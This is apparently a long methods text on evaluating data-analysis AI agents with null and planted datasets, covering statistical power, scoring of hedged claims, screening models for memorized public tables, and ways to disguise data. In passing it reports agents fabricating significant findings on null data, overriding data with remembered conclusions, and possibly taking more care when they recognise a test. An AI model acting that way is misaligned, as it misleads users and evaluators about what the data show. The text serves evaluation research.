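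Running an agent more than once on the same dataset becomes worthwhile when datasets are expensive. For an agent like Opus, Zhou and colleagues' cost formula implies that a new dataset would have to cost about six times as much as a run before a second run on each dataset was worth paying for. Making a dataset by shuffling a table costs almost nothing, so one run per dataset is usually best, with two or three on some of them to measure how much the agent's results vary between runs.

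### What repeated runs can measure

Repeated runs show what an agent tends to conclude about one dataset. Rewolinski and colleagues had 100 answers from Codex for each of their eleven original datasets. They drew random subsets and checked how often a subset led to the same result on the Yes and Overlap checks as the full 100. For eight datasets, 5 to 10 runs were enough for more than 95% agreement. The football dataset needed about 15. The schools dataset stayed below 50% agreement until about 50 runs, and the mortgage dataset did not settle until about 100, the full number of runs.

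The schools and mortgage datasets were slow because their average answers were close to the cutoff of 50. Very small sets of runs can also be misleading. If three answers all happen to be above 50, every resample of them will average above 50 too, and the Yes check will give a p-value of about 0.0001.

Repeated runs also help when comparing two agents, or two prompts, on the same datasets. A chance pattern that misleads one tends to mislead the other, so much of the variation between datasets cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variation between runs is then usually larger than the variation that remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result when Wang treated their scores as independent. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and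 also averaging over repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) use repeated runs to measure how much a result depends on the choice of analysis. Their "agentic bootstrap" has agents produce many different analyses of the same data, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data and repeats the same analysis. They gave Claude Code a survey of about 152,000 people and asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state. They ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas 20 times each, and each run fitted 100 models. A different agent reviewed the roughly 6,000 results for serious errors, and 4,392 passed.

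The researchers then compared a reported result t with this collection. Its m-value is

m = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t),

so a small m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave such an extreme result. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The reviewed analyses therefore included significant effects in both directions. Human teams had reported 897 results from the same survey, and 13.5% of these had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random picks from the agents' collection. Building the collection cost about $100.

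An m-value does not show whether an effect exists. If most of the analyses omit the same confounder, a false result can lie in the middle of the collection. The m-value also depends on which personas the researchers include. *Inference after coding agents* reproduced the personas' influence with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Simulated null datasets revealed a fault in GPT-6-Luna that varying the personas did not. When the prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", the model reported a significant result on 97 of the 99 datasets.

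Miao, Pritchard and Zou also tried the opposing personas on one version of the survey with the immigration figures shuffled among countries and years. The two groups' average estimates still differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data. This is good evidence that the persona changed the answer, but a false-positive rate can't be estimated from one shuffled dataset.

### Telling 10% from 5%

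Suppose an agent's true false-positive rate is p₁, and the builder wants to show that it differs from p₀ = 5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent null datasets is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

If the true rate is 10%, this gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 185.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of datasets needed because false positives come in whole numbers. With 185 datasets, the agent would have to report at least 16 false effects for the builder to rule out a 5% false-positive rate, and an agent with a 10% rate reports that many about 76% of the time. With 200 datasets, the chance of ruling out 5% is 79%. The study by He and colleagues, with 240 zero-effect experiments per model, was large enough to detect a difference between 5% and 10%. Comparing two agents with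 those rates takes about 435 datasets per agent if each analyses a different set. Giving both agents the same datasets usually reduces that number.

A very careless agent is easier to expose than a slightly careless one. An agent with a 30% false-positive rate has an 89% chance of reporting false effects in at least four of 20 datasets, compared with 13% for an agent with a 10% rate and 1.6% for one with a 5% rate.

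If an agent reports two false effects on 20 datasets, its measured rate is 10%, but the true rate is very uncertain. The Wilson interval, which Liu also uses, works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula for small counts:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the measured rate and z = 1.96. For two in 20, it runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. The agent could be as careful as a sound test or make false claims on nearly a third of null datasets.

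| False effects | Null datasets | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 20 | 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 40 | 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% |

*Inference after coding agents* also shows how using few datasets can create apparent differences between studies. It proposes rerunning an agent on subsamples of its data to learn how much more often it chooses an analysis when the result looks significant, then raising the p-value to compensate. On 34 null datasets from each of three studies, GPT-6-Luna's own p-values were significant in 99 of the 102 cases. The corrected test gave three false positives for the first study, none for the second and three for the third. The intervals for the rates of 8.8% and 0% overlap, at 3% to 23% and 0% to 10%, so the combined rate of 5.9% is more informative.

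### Null datasets that happen to look significant

A sound reference analysis will find a significant association by chance in about 10 of every 200 null tables. An agent that reports an effect in exactly those 10 has a false-positive rate of 5% and has done nothing wrong. If the builder discards those tables, each false report becomes more informative, because the reference analysis finds no significant association in the remaining 190, and any effect the agent reports there must come from a different analysis or a misreading.

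But 5% is no longer the right benchmark, because the expected rate now depends on how closely the agent's method resembles the builder's, which the builder can't know in advance. For example, suppose an agent uses another sound analysis, perhaps with one more covariate, and its test statistic has a correlation of 0.9 with the reference statistic. The agent will get a significant result in about 2% of the remaining tables.

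It is better to keep every table and report results for the two groups separately. An agent that reports effects in 10 of the 190 unremarkable tables and none of the other 10 also has an overall rate of 5%, but the reference analysis supports none of its 10 claims.

An unlucky set of tables can affect the conclusions even when the builder discards nothing. Liu compared how well agents and a regression test detected real predictors, after relaxing the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. In 51% of the 80 null series he used for matching, the best predictor looked significant before correction for multiple tests, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. Opus detected real predictors 6 percentage points more often than the test when he matched the rates on the 80 series, but 10 points less often when he matched them on the larger simulation. The intervals for both differences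 included zero, so neither comparison established which was better.

### Scoring pairs of null and planted datasets

The builder should report the false-positive rate and the sensitivity side by side. Suppose an agent analyses 40 matched pairs, with these results:

| | Effect reported on planted table | No effect reported on planted table |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect reported on null table** | 10 | 3 |
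| **No effect reported on null table** | 12 | 15 |

The false-positive rate is 13/40, or 32.5%, and the sensitivity is 22/40, or 55%. To test whether the planted effect changed the agent's answers, the builder applies McNemar's exact test to the 15 discordant pairs, in which the two answers differ. If the effect made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be 0.035.

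The test shows that the agent responds to the planted effect, but not that it is reliable, since it still reports effects in a third of the null tables. The same test can compare two prompts on the same null datasets. When Liu added the 5% rule to the instructions, 100 of the three agents' decisions on null series changed from positive to negative, and none changed the other way.

Sensitivity should count only effects that the agent identifies correctly. *Inference after coding agents* simulated 99 trials in which a support programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in every trial, but in 12 it had chosen an outcome that the programme did not affect. Counting any significant result would have given it a sensitivity of 100%.

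### Grading hedged answers

Many reports fall between a clear yes and a clear no, such as the "qualified yes" and "weak yes" that Codex gave on shuffled data. The builder should decide how to grade them before seeing any results. One possible scheme is:

| Agent's conclusion | Null table | Planted table |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | False positive | Detection |
| The drug may lower blood pressure (p = 0.08) | Hedged claim | Hedged claim |
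| The analysis found no significant difference | Correct | Miss |
| The data cannot settle the question | Correct | Miss |
| The drug has no effect | Correct, but overstated | Miss, and a false statement |

The scorer must treat hedged claims the same way on tables with a planted effect and on null tables. If an agent hedges on 20% of each kind, and hedges count as detections on planted tables but not as false positives on null ones, the agent gains 20 points of sensitivity with no increase in its false positive rate. The builder can calculate both rates twice, first counting hedges as effects and then as no effect.

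The last row matters because people often treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a study of 137 negative statements in psychology abstracts. Only 18% of the statements correctly reported just that the result was non-significant, and 23% inferred that the effect was absent from the population. On a null table, "the drug has no effect" is true, but the agent could not have learned that from a non-significant test.

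Asking the agent for a probability may not resolve the ambiguity. In all 3,990 of Liu's runs with the commercial agents before introducing the 5% rule, the agent gave a positive conclusion exactly when it put its forecast's chance of winning at 50% or more. The exact probability added little to the conclusion as a predictor of which forecasts won.

Graders should not know which table the agent analysed, and they should judge what the report claims rather than whether they like the analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou asked reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training whether each of 40 analyses contained a serious error. The reviewers often disagreed, with an average agreement score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement.

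## How much of public datasets do language models remember?

Few builders have a hospital's private records, so most start from public datasets. Language models may have read these during training, along with tutorials that print their rows and papers that report their results. An agent may therefore know something about a null dataset's source before it opens the file. Suppose a hospital had published its blood pressure table years ago:

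| What a model may remember | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Column names and format | The outcome column is "sbp", and −9 means a missing value | Ask for the columns and their permitted values |
| Statistics | Blood pressure has a correlation of 0.4 with age | Ask for the figures, or have the model generate rows and compare them with the real ones |
| Individual rows | The 212th patient is a 71-year-old woman with a reading of 148 | Have the model continue the file |
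| Published conclusion | The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg | Ask the research question without supplying any data |

A model may have only some of this knowledge. For example, it can learn a conclusion from a paper's abstract without having seen the data.

### Column names and statistics

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) first asked GPT-4 directly about datasets. It correctly listed the occupations in Adult, a table of American census records that researchers use to predict income. It said it did not know the columns of FICO, a credit dataset that people can download only after signing an agreement. But it listed those columns correctly when the prompt included examples from other datasets, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it does not remember a dataset.

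One test of whether the models knew a dataset's statistics was to give them its name and column names and have them generate 1,000 rows. For California Housing, a table of house prices, the correlations in the generated rows closely matched the real ones. For the FICO dataset they did not, which suggests the models knew the column names but little about the data.

A model may also decline to recall published figures that still influence its answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested whether three models could recall published survey results. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown", the models declined all 180 times. When two of them then had to give their best recollection, their average errors were 7.1 and 7.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 points when the prompt had asked for an estimate without mentioning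 memory. The improvement is small and might come from the change in wording, but it means the refusals are not good evidence that the models remember nothing.

### Reproducing exact rows

In a longer paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) used four tests to find out whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce a file word for word:

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to write | Example with GPT-4 |
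|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The opening rows of the file | The next rows | Adult: seven rows, all correct |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place | The next row | Iris: 125 of 136 correct |
| Feature completion | One row without its most distinctive value | The missing value | Diabetes: 243 of 250 correct |
| First token | Consecutive rows from a random place | The first few characters of the next row | Iris: 131 of 136 correct |

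The missing value in the diabetes example is a score with three decimal places. A model might infer a patient's sex from the other columns, but it could hardly infer that score, so 243 correct answers are very strong evidence of memorization. Other results need to be compared with ordinary statistical prediction. For example, GPT-4 gave the right first characters for 27% of Adult's rows, but statistical prediction achieves 26%.

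The next table shows how often the two models completed rows and distinctive values exactly.

| Dataset | Rows, GPT-3.5 | Rows, GPT-4 | Distinctive values, GPT-3.5 | Distinctive values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (passengers) | 78% | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 26% | 92% | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Wine (chemical analyses) | 10% | 51% | 43% | 74% |
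| Diabetes (medical measurements) | 7% | 32% | 95% | 97% |
| Adult | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| California Housing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| FICO | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Spaceship Titanic (fictional, released in 2022) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Both models could continue the opening rows of Adult and California Housing but could not complete rows from elsewhere in the files. Bordt and colleagues point out that opening rows often appear in programming notebooks. A builder who tried only the header test might therefore think a model had memorized a whole file when it had memorized only the beginning. Duplicate rows can also mislead a builder. One of the FICO rows a model completed was a string of −9s that occurs many times in the file.

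Memory also improved the models' predictions. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 20 rows from the Titanic data and asked it to predict which other passengers survived. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Its accuracy fell to 82% when the researchers removed the names and slightly changed some numbers. On five datasets with no evidence of memorization, GPT-4 never beat logistic regression.

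Stock prices gave an even clearer result. GPT-4 was given 20 days of the NASDAQ index and predicted the next day's value. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which was covered by its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which wasn't. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

### Telling real rows from scrambled ones

A model that can't reproduce a dataset exactly may still retain a lot of information about it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions instead of exact reproduction. It studies seven open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families and eight public datasets, and reports multiple-choice results for six of the models.

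In a completion question, the model sees a row with about a fifth of its values hidden and picks the right ones from five options. In an existence question, it sees five complete rows and picks the one that is really in the dataset. Guessing gives 20%. The researchers asked both types of question about four versions of each dataset:

- the real data
- a version with each column resampled independently
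- a version that consistently swaps values within each column, so that every "married" might become "divorced" and high numbers become low
- a version with codes in place of column names and categories, and no mention of the dataset's name

Resampling each column independently is almost the same as shuffling it. The second version is therefore built like a column-wise null dataset, and comparing it with the real data shows whether a model can tell real rows from scrambled ones. Here are the completion scores of Llama-70B, the largest of the six models:

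| Dataset | Real | Resampled | Swapped | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72% | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| Credit (card customers) | 39% | 23% | 32% | 68% |
| Iris | 53% | 25% | 12% | 17% |
| Titanic | 57% | 54% | 12% | 28% |
| Mushroom | 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Llama-70B did much better on real Iris rows than on resampled ones. With Titanic the difference was only 3 points, which could easily be chance because each score comes from about 200 questions, but both scores were far above 20%. The visible part of a resampled row contains no information about the hidden part, so the model must have known which values are common in each column. Adult shows the same pattern on the existence questions, where Llama-70B picked the right row 52% of the time in the real data and 49% in the resampled data. It was probably choosing the row with the most ordinary values.

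Silvestri and colleagues call a dataset contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than random guessing on the real version. By this rule, four of the eight datasets were contaminated: Adult and Titanic for all six models, Credit for five and Iris for four. Larger models usually showed stronger signs of contamination. The researchers correctly found no contamination in a newly simulated dataset, but they also found none in Mushroom, which has been public for decades.

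Silvestri and colleagues also ran Bordt and colleagues' tests on their own models. No model reproduced any row of Adult in 250 attempts, and none reproduced more than 12 rows of Titanic. They conclude that verbatim tests are too coarse to detect contamination.

Their own rule has the opposite weakness, because a model can beat random guessing without remembering anything. In Adult, anyone listed as a husband is almost certainly male and married. In Credit, each customer has card bills for six successive months, so a missing bill probably resembles those from adjacent months. Llama-70B scored 68% on Credit when the names were hidden and only 39% when they were visible, which is hard to explain by memory of the named dataset. A verbatim test can miss much of what a model remembers, but a clear success is hard to explain without memory.

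### Tests on 2026 models

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 by leaving one class out of the labelled examples in its prompt. For Iris, which contains three species, the prompt might include every labelled row for two of them, and the model then has to label flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt has never seen the third label, so its accuracy should be zero. All eight conventional methods scored zero, but Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent for Wine and a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes.

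The columns had numbers instead of names, so if Claude recognized the datasets, it did so from the values. But Claude may also have guessed some labels. The prompt for the main experiments states that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. If the memory test used the same prompt and every example had the label 1, Claude could have guessed that rows unlike the examples were 0s. Guessing is easiest when the classes look very different, as they do in all four datasets. It can't be the whole explanation, because Garnelo and Czarnecki did not classify four other two-class datasets as memorized. A builder can avoid the problem by using arbitrary labels such as "K" and "T" and checking whether the model produces the original ones. Even then, a correct answer would show that the model recognizes the dataset and knows its classes, not that it remembers each row.

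For a few models, researchers can search the training data. Gorla and Puduppully (2026) did this for Tabula-8B, a model trained on millions of public tables, in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*. Tabula-8B had scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment. Its training data contained all 753 rows of that dataset, including the answers, although some column names were slightly different. A search therefore has to match values as well as column names.

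They found no rows from another dataset, yet Tabula-8B predicted the day of the week of an exercise session in that dataset with 99.4% accuracy. The table included each session's date, and one date appeared with its weekday in 844 records from unrelated tables. A builder should therefore check whether a model could answer the question from general knowledge, even if the dataset was not in the model's training data.

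### Remembering the conclusion

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. In a separate memory test, they gave it each paper's reference and main claim but no data. Claude reported knowing 14 of the papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published one.

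This is reassuring about exact results, but less so about conclusions. The prompt asked for both the direction and the size of each effect, but the published results cover only the size. Direction matters more for a null dataset, because an agent that remembers "the drug works" can give a false positive without remembering a number. The prompt also told Claude not to guess, and the survey test shows that such caution can hide partial memory. The papers were a broad sample from 2009 to 2018, and most were probably less famous than the football referee study, whose findings some agents recalled in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs.

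Recognizing a study and knowing its results are also separate abilities. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can imitate the participants in published experiments. Two models usually recognized the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment, but did not reproduce how people behaved in it. In another experiment, a model reproduced the participants' behaviour without recognizing the study. Imitating participants is a different task from analysing data, but a builder should test separately whether a model recognizes a study and whether it knows the results.

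### Screening a source dataset

These tests suggest a procedure to run before making any null datasets. It should use the exact model that will power the agent, with web search, code and file access switched off so that the model can't look anything up. Each question should start a new session.

1. Name the dataset and ask for its columns and their permitted values. Include a few examples from other datasets to show the format.
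2. Ask for some averages and correlations, first allowing "unknown" and then requiring a best guess.
3. Show about 20 rows without a title and ask which study they come from. *CogGym* (2026) uses a similar test with descriptions of psychology experiments, and scores an answer by how closely the title the model gives matches the real one.
4. Run the header test, then ask for at least 25 rows from random places and 25 distinctive values. Bordt and colleagues' free program, tabmemcheck, does this.
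5. Ask about 200 completion questions on the real data and 200 on a column-wise shuffle, and compare the scores.
6. Ask the research question without any data, again with and without the option of "unknown". Repeat it several times and record the direction of the answer as well as the size.
7. Repeat the steps with a table that the model can't have seen, such as a private or newly simulated one with similar columns.

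The last step shows how well the model does without memory. Any model will predict that a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure, so a correct answer about a published trial is little evidence of memory if the model gives the same answer about an invented one. The comparison also helps with the completion questions, where a model can infer the right answer without remembering it.

It is usually harmless if the model can reproduce only the column names. If it can reproduce rows, name the study or give its conclusion, the builder should choose another source, simulate new patients, or disguise the data and repeat the tests on the disguised version.

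A model that fails every test may still remember something that the prompts did not bring out. A dataset is safer if nobody has published it or if it appeared after the model's training data ended, but the second protection ends once a newer model has trained on the dataset. Bordt and colleagues found that their main version of GPT-4 did not know the columns of Spaceship Titanic, but a later version with more recent training data did. The builder therefore has to repeat the screening whenever the agent gets a new model.

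## How does a remembered dataset spoil the test, and what disguises it?

The most widely used Titanic file lists 891 passengers. About 74% of the women and 19% of the men survived, and many tutorials print these figures. Suppose a builder shuffles the survival column and asks an agent whether survival differed by sex. Both groups' survival rates will now be near the overall 38%, usually within 7 percentage points of each other.

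An agent that remembers the real figures can spoil this test in two ways. It may report that women were far more likely to survive, although the table no longer shows this. A scorer would think the agent had fabricated a finding, when it had recalled a fact about the real passengers. Or the agent may notice that the survival rates are wrong, guess that someone altered the file to test it, and take more care than it would with an ordinary table.

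These errors push the measured false-positive rate in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Suppose an agent reports false effects on 20% of unfamiliar null tables. On the shuffled Titanic data, it reports the old finding from memory in 10% of runs, recognises the alteration and claims nothing in 40%, and analyses the data normally in the other 50%. Its measured false-positive rate is 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. This matches the rate on unfamiliar tables only by coincidence, and you can't tell from it that half the runs depended on memory.

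### Telling recall from fabrication

Testing the agent on several different shuffles helps to separate the two. Men will have the higher survival rate in about half of them. An agent that mistakes noise for a finding will tend to favour whichever sex happens to do better in each shuffle, while one that recalls the finding will favour women every time.

The builder can also reverse the effect while keeping the file's total of 342 survivors, by assigning survival to 59 randomly chosen women and 283 randomly chosen men. Then 19% of the women and 49% of the men survive.

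| What the agent does | Original table | Shuffled table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the data | Women survived more | No difference | Men survived more |
| Recalls the published finding | Women survived more | Women survived more | Women survived more |
| Mistakes noise for a finding | Women survived more | Either, depending on the shuffle | Men survived more |
| Recognises the alteration | Women survived more | No difference, or a warning | Men survived more, with a warning |

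Transcripts also help distinguish remembered results from misread ones. If the agent's code prints survival rates of 39% and 38% but its report gives 74% and 19%, the figures came from memory. If the report quotes the printed rates and calls the difference significant, the agent misread its results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* describes an answer that clearly did not come from the data. The researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked which gene identifies a certain cell type, to which the correct answer was PECAM1. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left".

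In other cases, it is unclear whether the agent remembered the result. Codex answered 60 on the shuffled tooth data from Rewolinski and colleagues and wrote that modern humans tend to lose more teeth, the same conclusion it reached on the original data. It may have recalled the published finding, misread its p-values or echoed the question, which was whether humans lose more teeth. Replacing "more" with "fewer" in some runs would show how much the wording mattered.

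An agent may also leave its reasons out of the transcript. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, most runs that kept the original answer after the data were reversed never mentioned a conflict. However, the agents were asked separately whether the data supported their answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversed data. A builder can add the same question to the task.

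An agent's warning about altered Titanic data is useful to its user, since a file that contradicts a famous record may well be corrupt. The builder should record such warnings separately, because they show that the agent recognised the data. Recognition is harder to detect when the agent gives no warning. One sign would be a lower false-positive rate on a famous dataset than on an unfamiliar one of the same size and structure.

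### How often memory overrides the data

When the researchers reversed the evidence about gene activity, Claude agents followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Across all the agents, about one in five correct answers stayed the same both when the evidence was removed and when it was reversed, as recall would predict. A similar share stayed the same when the evidence was removed but changed when it was reversed, probably because those agents had reached the answer by ruling out the other options.

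Codex was much more responsive to the data. On the shuffled versions of eleven public datasets, its average answers were all on the "no" side. Before shuffling, its average for the tooth data, for example, was 94 out of 100, and it would have stayed high if Codex had mainly been repeating published findings. But Codex was told to judge by statistical significance and could answer anywhere on a scale, while the gene questions forced a choice among named options. The result also doesn't rule out the opposite error, because an agent that recognised that the data had been shuffled would answer "no" too.

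Models can even give new data too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose a series of experiments and tracked how their beliefs changed. All the models drew stronger conclusions from each new result than a rational agent would have.

Memory may matter more when the analysis is harder. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) asked models 214 questions about pairs of tables, one true and one with altered facts. Strong models could often look up a single value but were less reliable when they had to combine tables or reason about dates.

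An agent may also undo the builder's changes while cleaning the data. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) gave 57 well-known films the wrong directors, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and asked language models to clean the tables. Four commercial models restored the real director in 68% to 100% of cases. Because that was arguably a sensible correction, the researchers also told the models to trust the table over their own knowledge. GPT-6.1-Sol then restored none, but the other three still restored 18% to 40%. Models rarely restored the real cities of hospitals and breweries, which are less famous facts.

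### Four formats of the same data

A builder who has to use a famous dataset can try to disguise it. Bordt and colleagues compared four formats, each building on the one before:

- **Original:** the public file's own names and values, with the dataset's name in the prompt.
- **Perturbed:** numbers changed by about 1%, and names and other identifiers replaced. The prompt still names the dataset.
- **Recoded:** columns and categories reworded, so that "BMI" becomes "Body mass index" and "0" becomes "False". Numbers have two decimal places, and the prompt no longer names the dataset.
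- **Standardised:** columns called X1, X2 and so on, categories turned into numbers, and every numeric column rescaled to have an average of zero and the same variance.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it predicted labels from 20 examples, as in the Titanic test described earlier. The first five datasets had been public for years. ACS Income (made from 2022 census data) and FICO showed no evidence of memorization.

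| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Recoded | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| FICO | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |

Accuracy on the five older datasets fell by an average of 6 percentage points between the original and recoded formats. It barely changed on the other two, so the drop probably occurred because recoding blocked GPT-4's memory of the older datasets. Standardising, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 20 points on ACS Income, even though there was little memory to block. GPT-4 had been using its general knowledge of how age, education and work relate to income, and after standardising it could no longer identify the columns.

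After standardising, a data-analysis agent could run a regression on X1 and X2 as easily as on age and dose, but it would no longer know which columns to adjust for. In the hospital's table, it could not tell that age comes before treatment and that heart rate was measured after it. It also could not notice an error such as a patient's age recorded as 212.

### Neutral and swapped column names

Rewolinski and colleagues tried changing only the column names, in two ways. One version replaced them with "feature1", "feature2" and so on. The other swapped the existing names among the columns but left the descriptions in a separate file unchanged. Neither change affected Codex's final scores much. However, the question still mentioned footballers' skin tone or hurricanes' names, so this result does not show that neutral names hide a dataset.

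The researchers also examined individual steps of the analysis, using a different agent on ten of the datasets. A language model scored how similar each pair of analyses was. The choice of predictor was the most stable step and the conclusion was the least stable. Swapped names tended to cause the largest deviations in the conclusion. However, runs with swapped names differed from one another about as much as they differed from ordinary runs. Swapping names made the agent less consistent without pushing it towards a particular answer, so average scores could stay almost the same.

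Swapping column names is useful for testing whether an agent reads the documentation, but it disguises a dataset poorly. A column called "age" that contains blood pressures looks like a mistake, and an agent that overlooks it will answer a different question from the one asked.

### Renamed people, places and companies

*Cleaning or Recalling?* gives the most detailed evidence on invented names. It replaced the names in public tables with made-up ones, some built from English words and others from meaningless syllables, and asked models to repair the same errors in the same cells. In 190 rows about films, a range such as "2014 2015 2016" had replaced the release year, and the middle year was correct 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year in 91% of the rows with real names, but in only 18% with word-based names and 13% with syllable-based names, although the ranges were identical.

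The model also got 96% right on a new set of real films with the same kind of error. A separate test found no positive evidence that it had memorized the benchmark's rows. The model therefore seems to have relied on knowing the films rather than remembering the table. A builder who uses renaming to hide a dataset's origin can also remove knowledge that a competent analyst would use.

Replacing real items with invented ones can make some missing information impossible to recover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored 78 of 190 missing film identifiers for the real films but none for the invented ones, whose identifiers were random numbers that nobody could have known. Scoring that failure as poor analysis would be unfair. When the answer was in the table, renaming usually did little harm. Seven of eight models were no worse at separating cities from states in a table of beers after the researchers replaced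 the brewery names with syllables.

Invented names need careful checking. Yang and colleagues created about 41,000 of them and ran 506 checks on the finished tables. A one-word city name needed a one-word replacement, because a longer one could look like a city and state run together, one of the errors the models had to repair. An invented film title could reveal the original if it kept the same punctuation or numbers. The researchers built all the syllable names from just 24 syllables, which made it possible to reconstruct 95 damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired 74 of these, and the other commercial models repaired 8 to 12.

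Even a well-made alias may not stop a model from recognising the data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), researchers removed company names from news reports and asked models to pick the company from four candidates. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%, because details such as a drug approval or the number of shops revealed the company. Likewise, one study in the gene experiments remained recognisable after the researchers replaced every gene name with a code.

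Aliases also have to match in everything the agent reads. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests trading agents under all four combinations of real or hidden company names and real or hidden dates. Its software translates each alias before fetching data and translates the results back, so the agent never sees a real name, even in a tool's output. Although the aliases change between sessions, the prices and returns stay the same, so a model that has memorised those numbers could still recognise them.

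The builder should therefore repeat the recognition tests on the disguised table. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) asks a model to name the company and date in a masked text, guessing if unsure, and accepts the text only if the model identifies neither.

### Changes to numbers, units and rows

Changing numbers slightly makes exact rows harder to recognise and barely affects the statistics. Random errors of 1% in a blood pressure of 140 mmHg are about 1.4 mmHg, compared with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg between patients, so they would weaken a correlation by only about 0.2%. If the errors are independent of treatment, the null also remains true. But the builder has to recalculate totals and other derived columns, and leave codes such as −9 for a missing value unchanged. Small errors also preserve the overall pattern, so women in a perturbed Titanic file still survive far more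 often than men.

Converting units doesn't change correlations or p-values. A reading of 148 mmHg becomes 19.7 kilopascals, which no longer matches the public file character for character. But a model can convert it back, and most hospitals don't record blood pressure in kilopascals. The builder must also convert any effect size in the answer key.

Removing rows changes the table's length and its exact averages, but every remaining row is still real and recognisable. Removing rows also reduces power. If an effect explains 1% of the variance, halving a table of 1,000 patients lowers the chance of detecting it from 89% to 61%.

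### New and unpublished data

Data that a model has never seen don't need to be disguised to stop it from recalling their rows. The main problem is access. A hospital may refuse to release its records, and if they must stay private, other researchers can't check the test. Publishing the records allows checking, but later models could then train on them.

A new dataset can still describe things a model already knows about. *Cleaning or Recalling?* used a July 2026 register of American hospitals as fresh data. All the quality measures had changed since the public benchmark, but 33 of the 34 hospitals were in both. The four commercial models did slightly better on the new table than on the old one. Similarly, a new census will probably show that people with more education earn more, so an agent that knows this from older data can report it without analysing the new data. If the builder has removed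 the relationship, that report will be a false positive, even though nobody has published the new table.

### The cost of removing meaning

An agent's general beliefs can influence its analysis even when there is no dataset to remember. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) simulated health records and, without changing the numbers, told agents that the exposure was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". In one version of the records, the exposure had no effect on throat cancer, but an analysis that wrongly adjusted for later doctor visits and medication could make it look harmful. GLM-5.2 chose such an analysis for its final answer in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%. Neither model did so in the vaccine runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the mistake under both labels.

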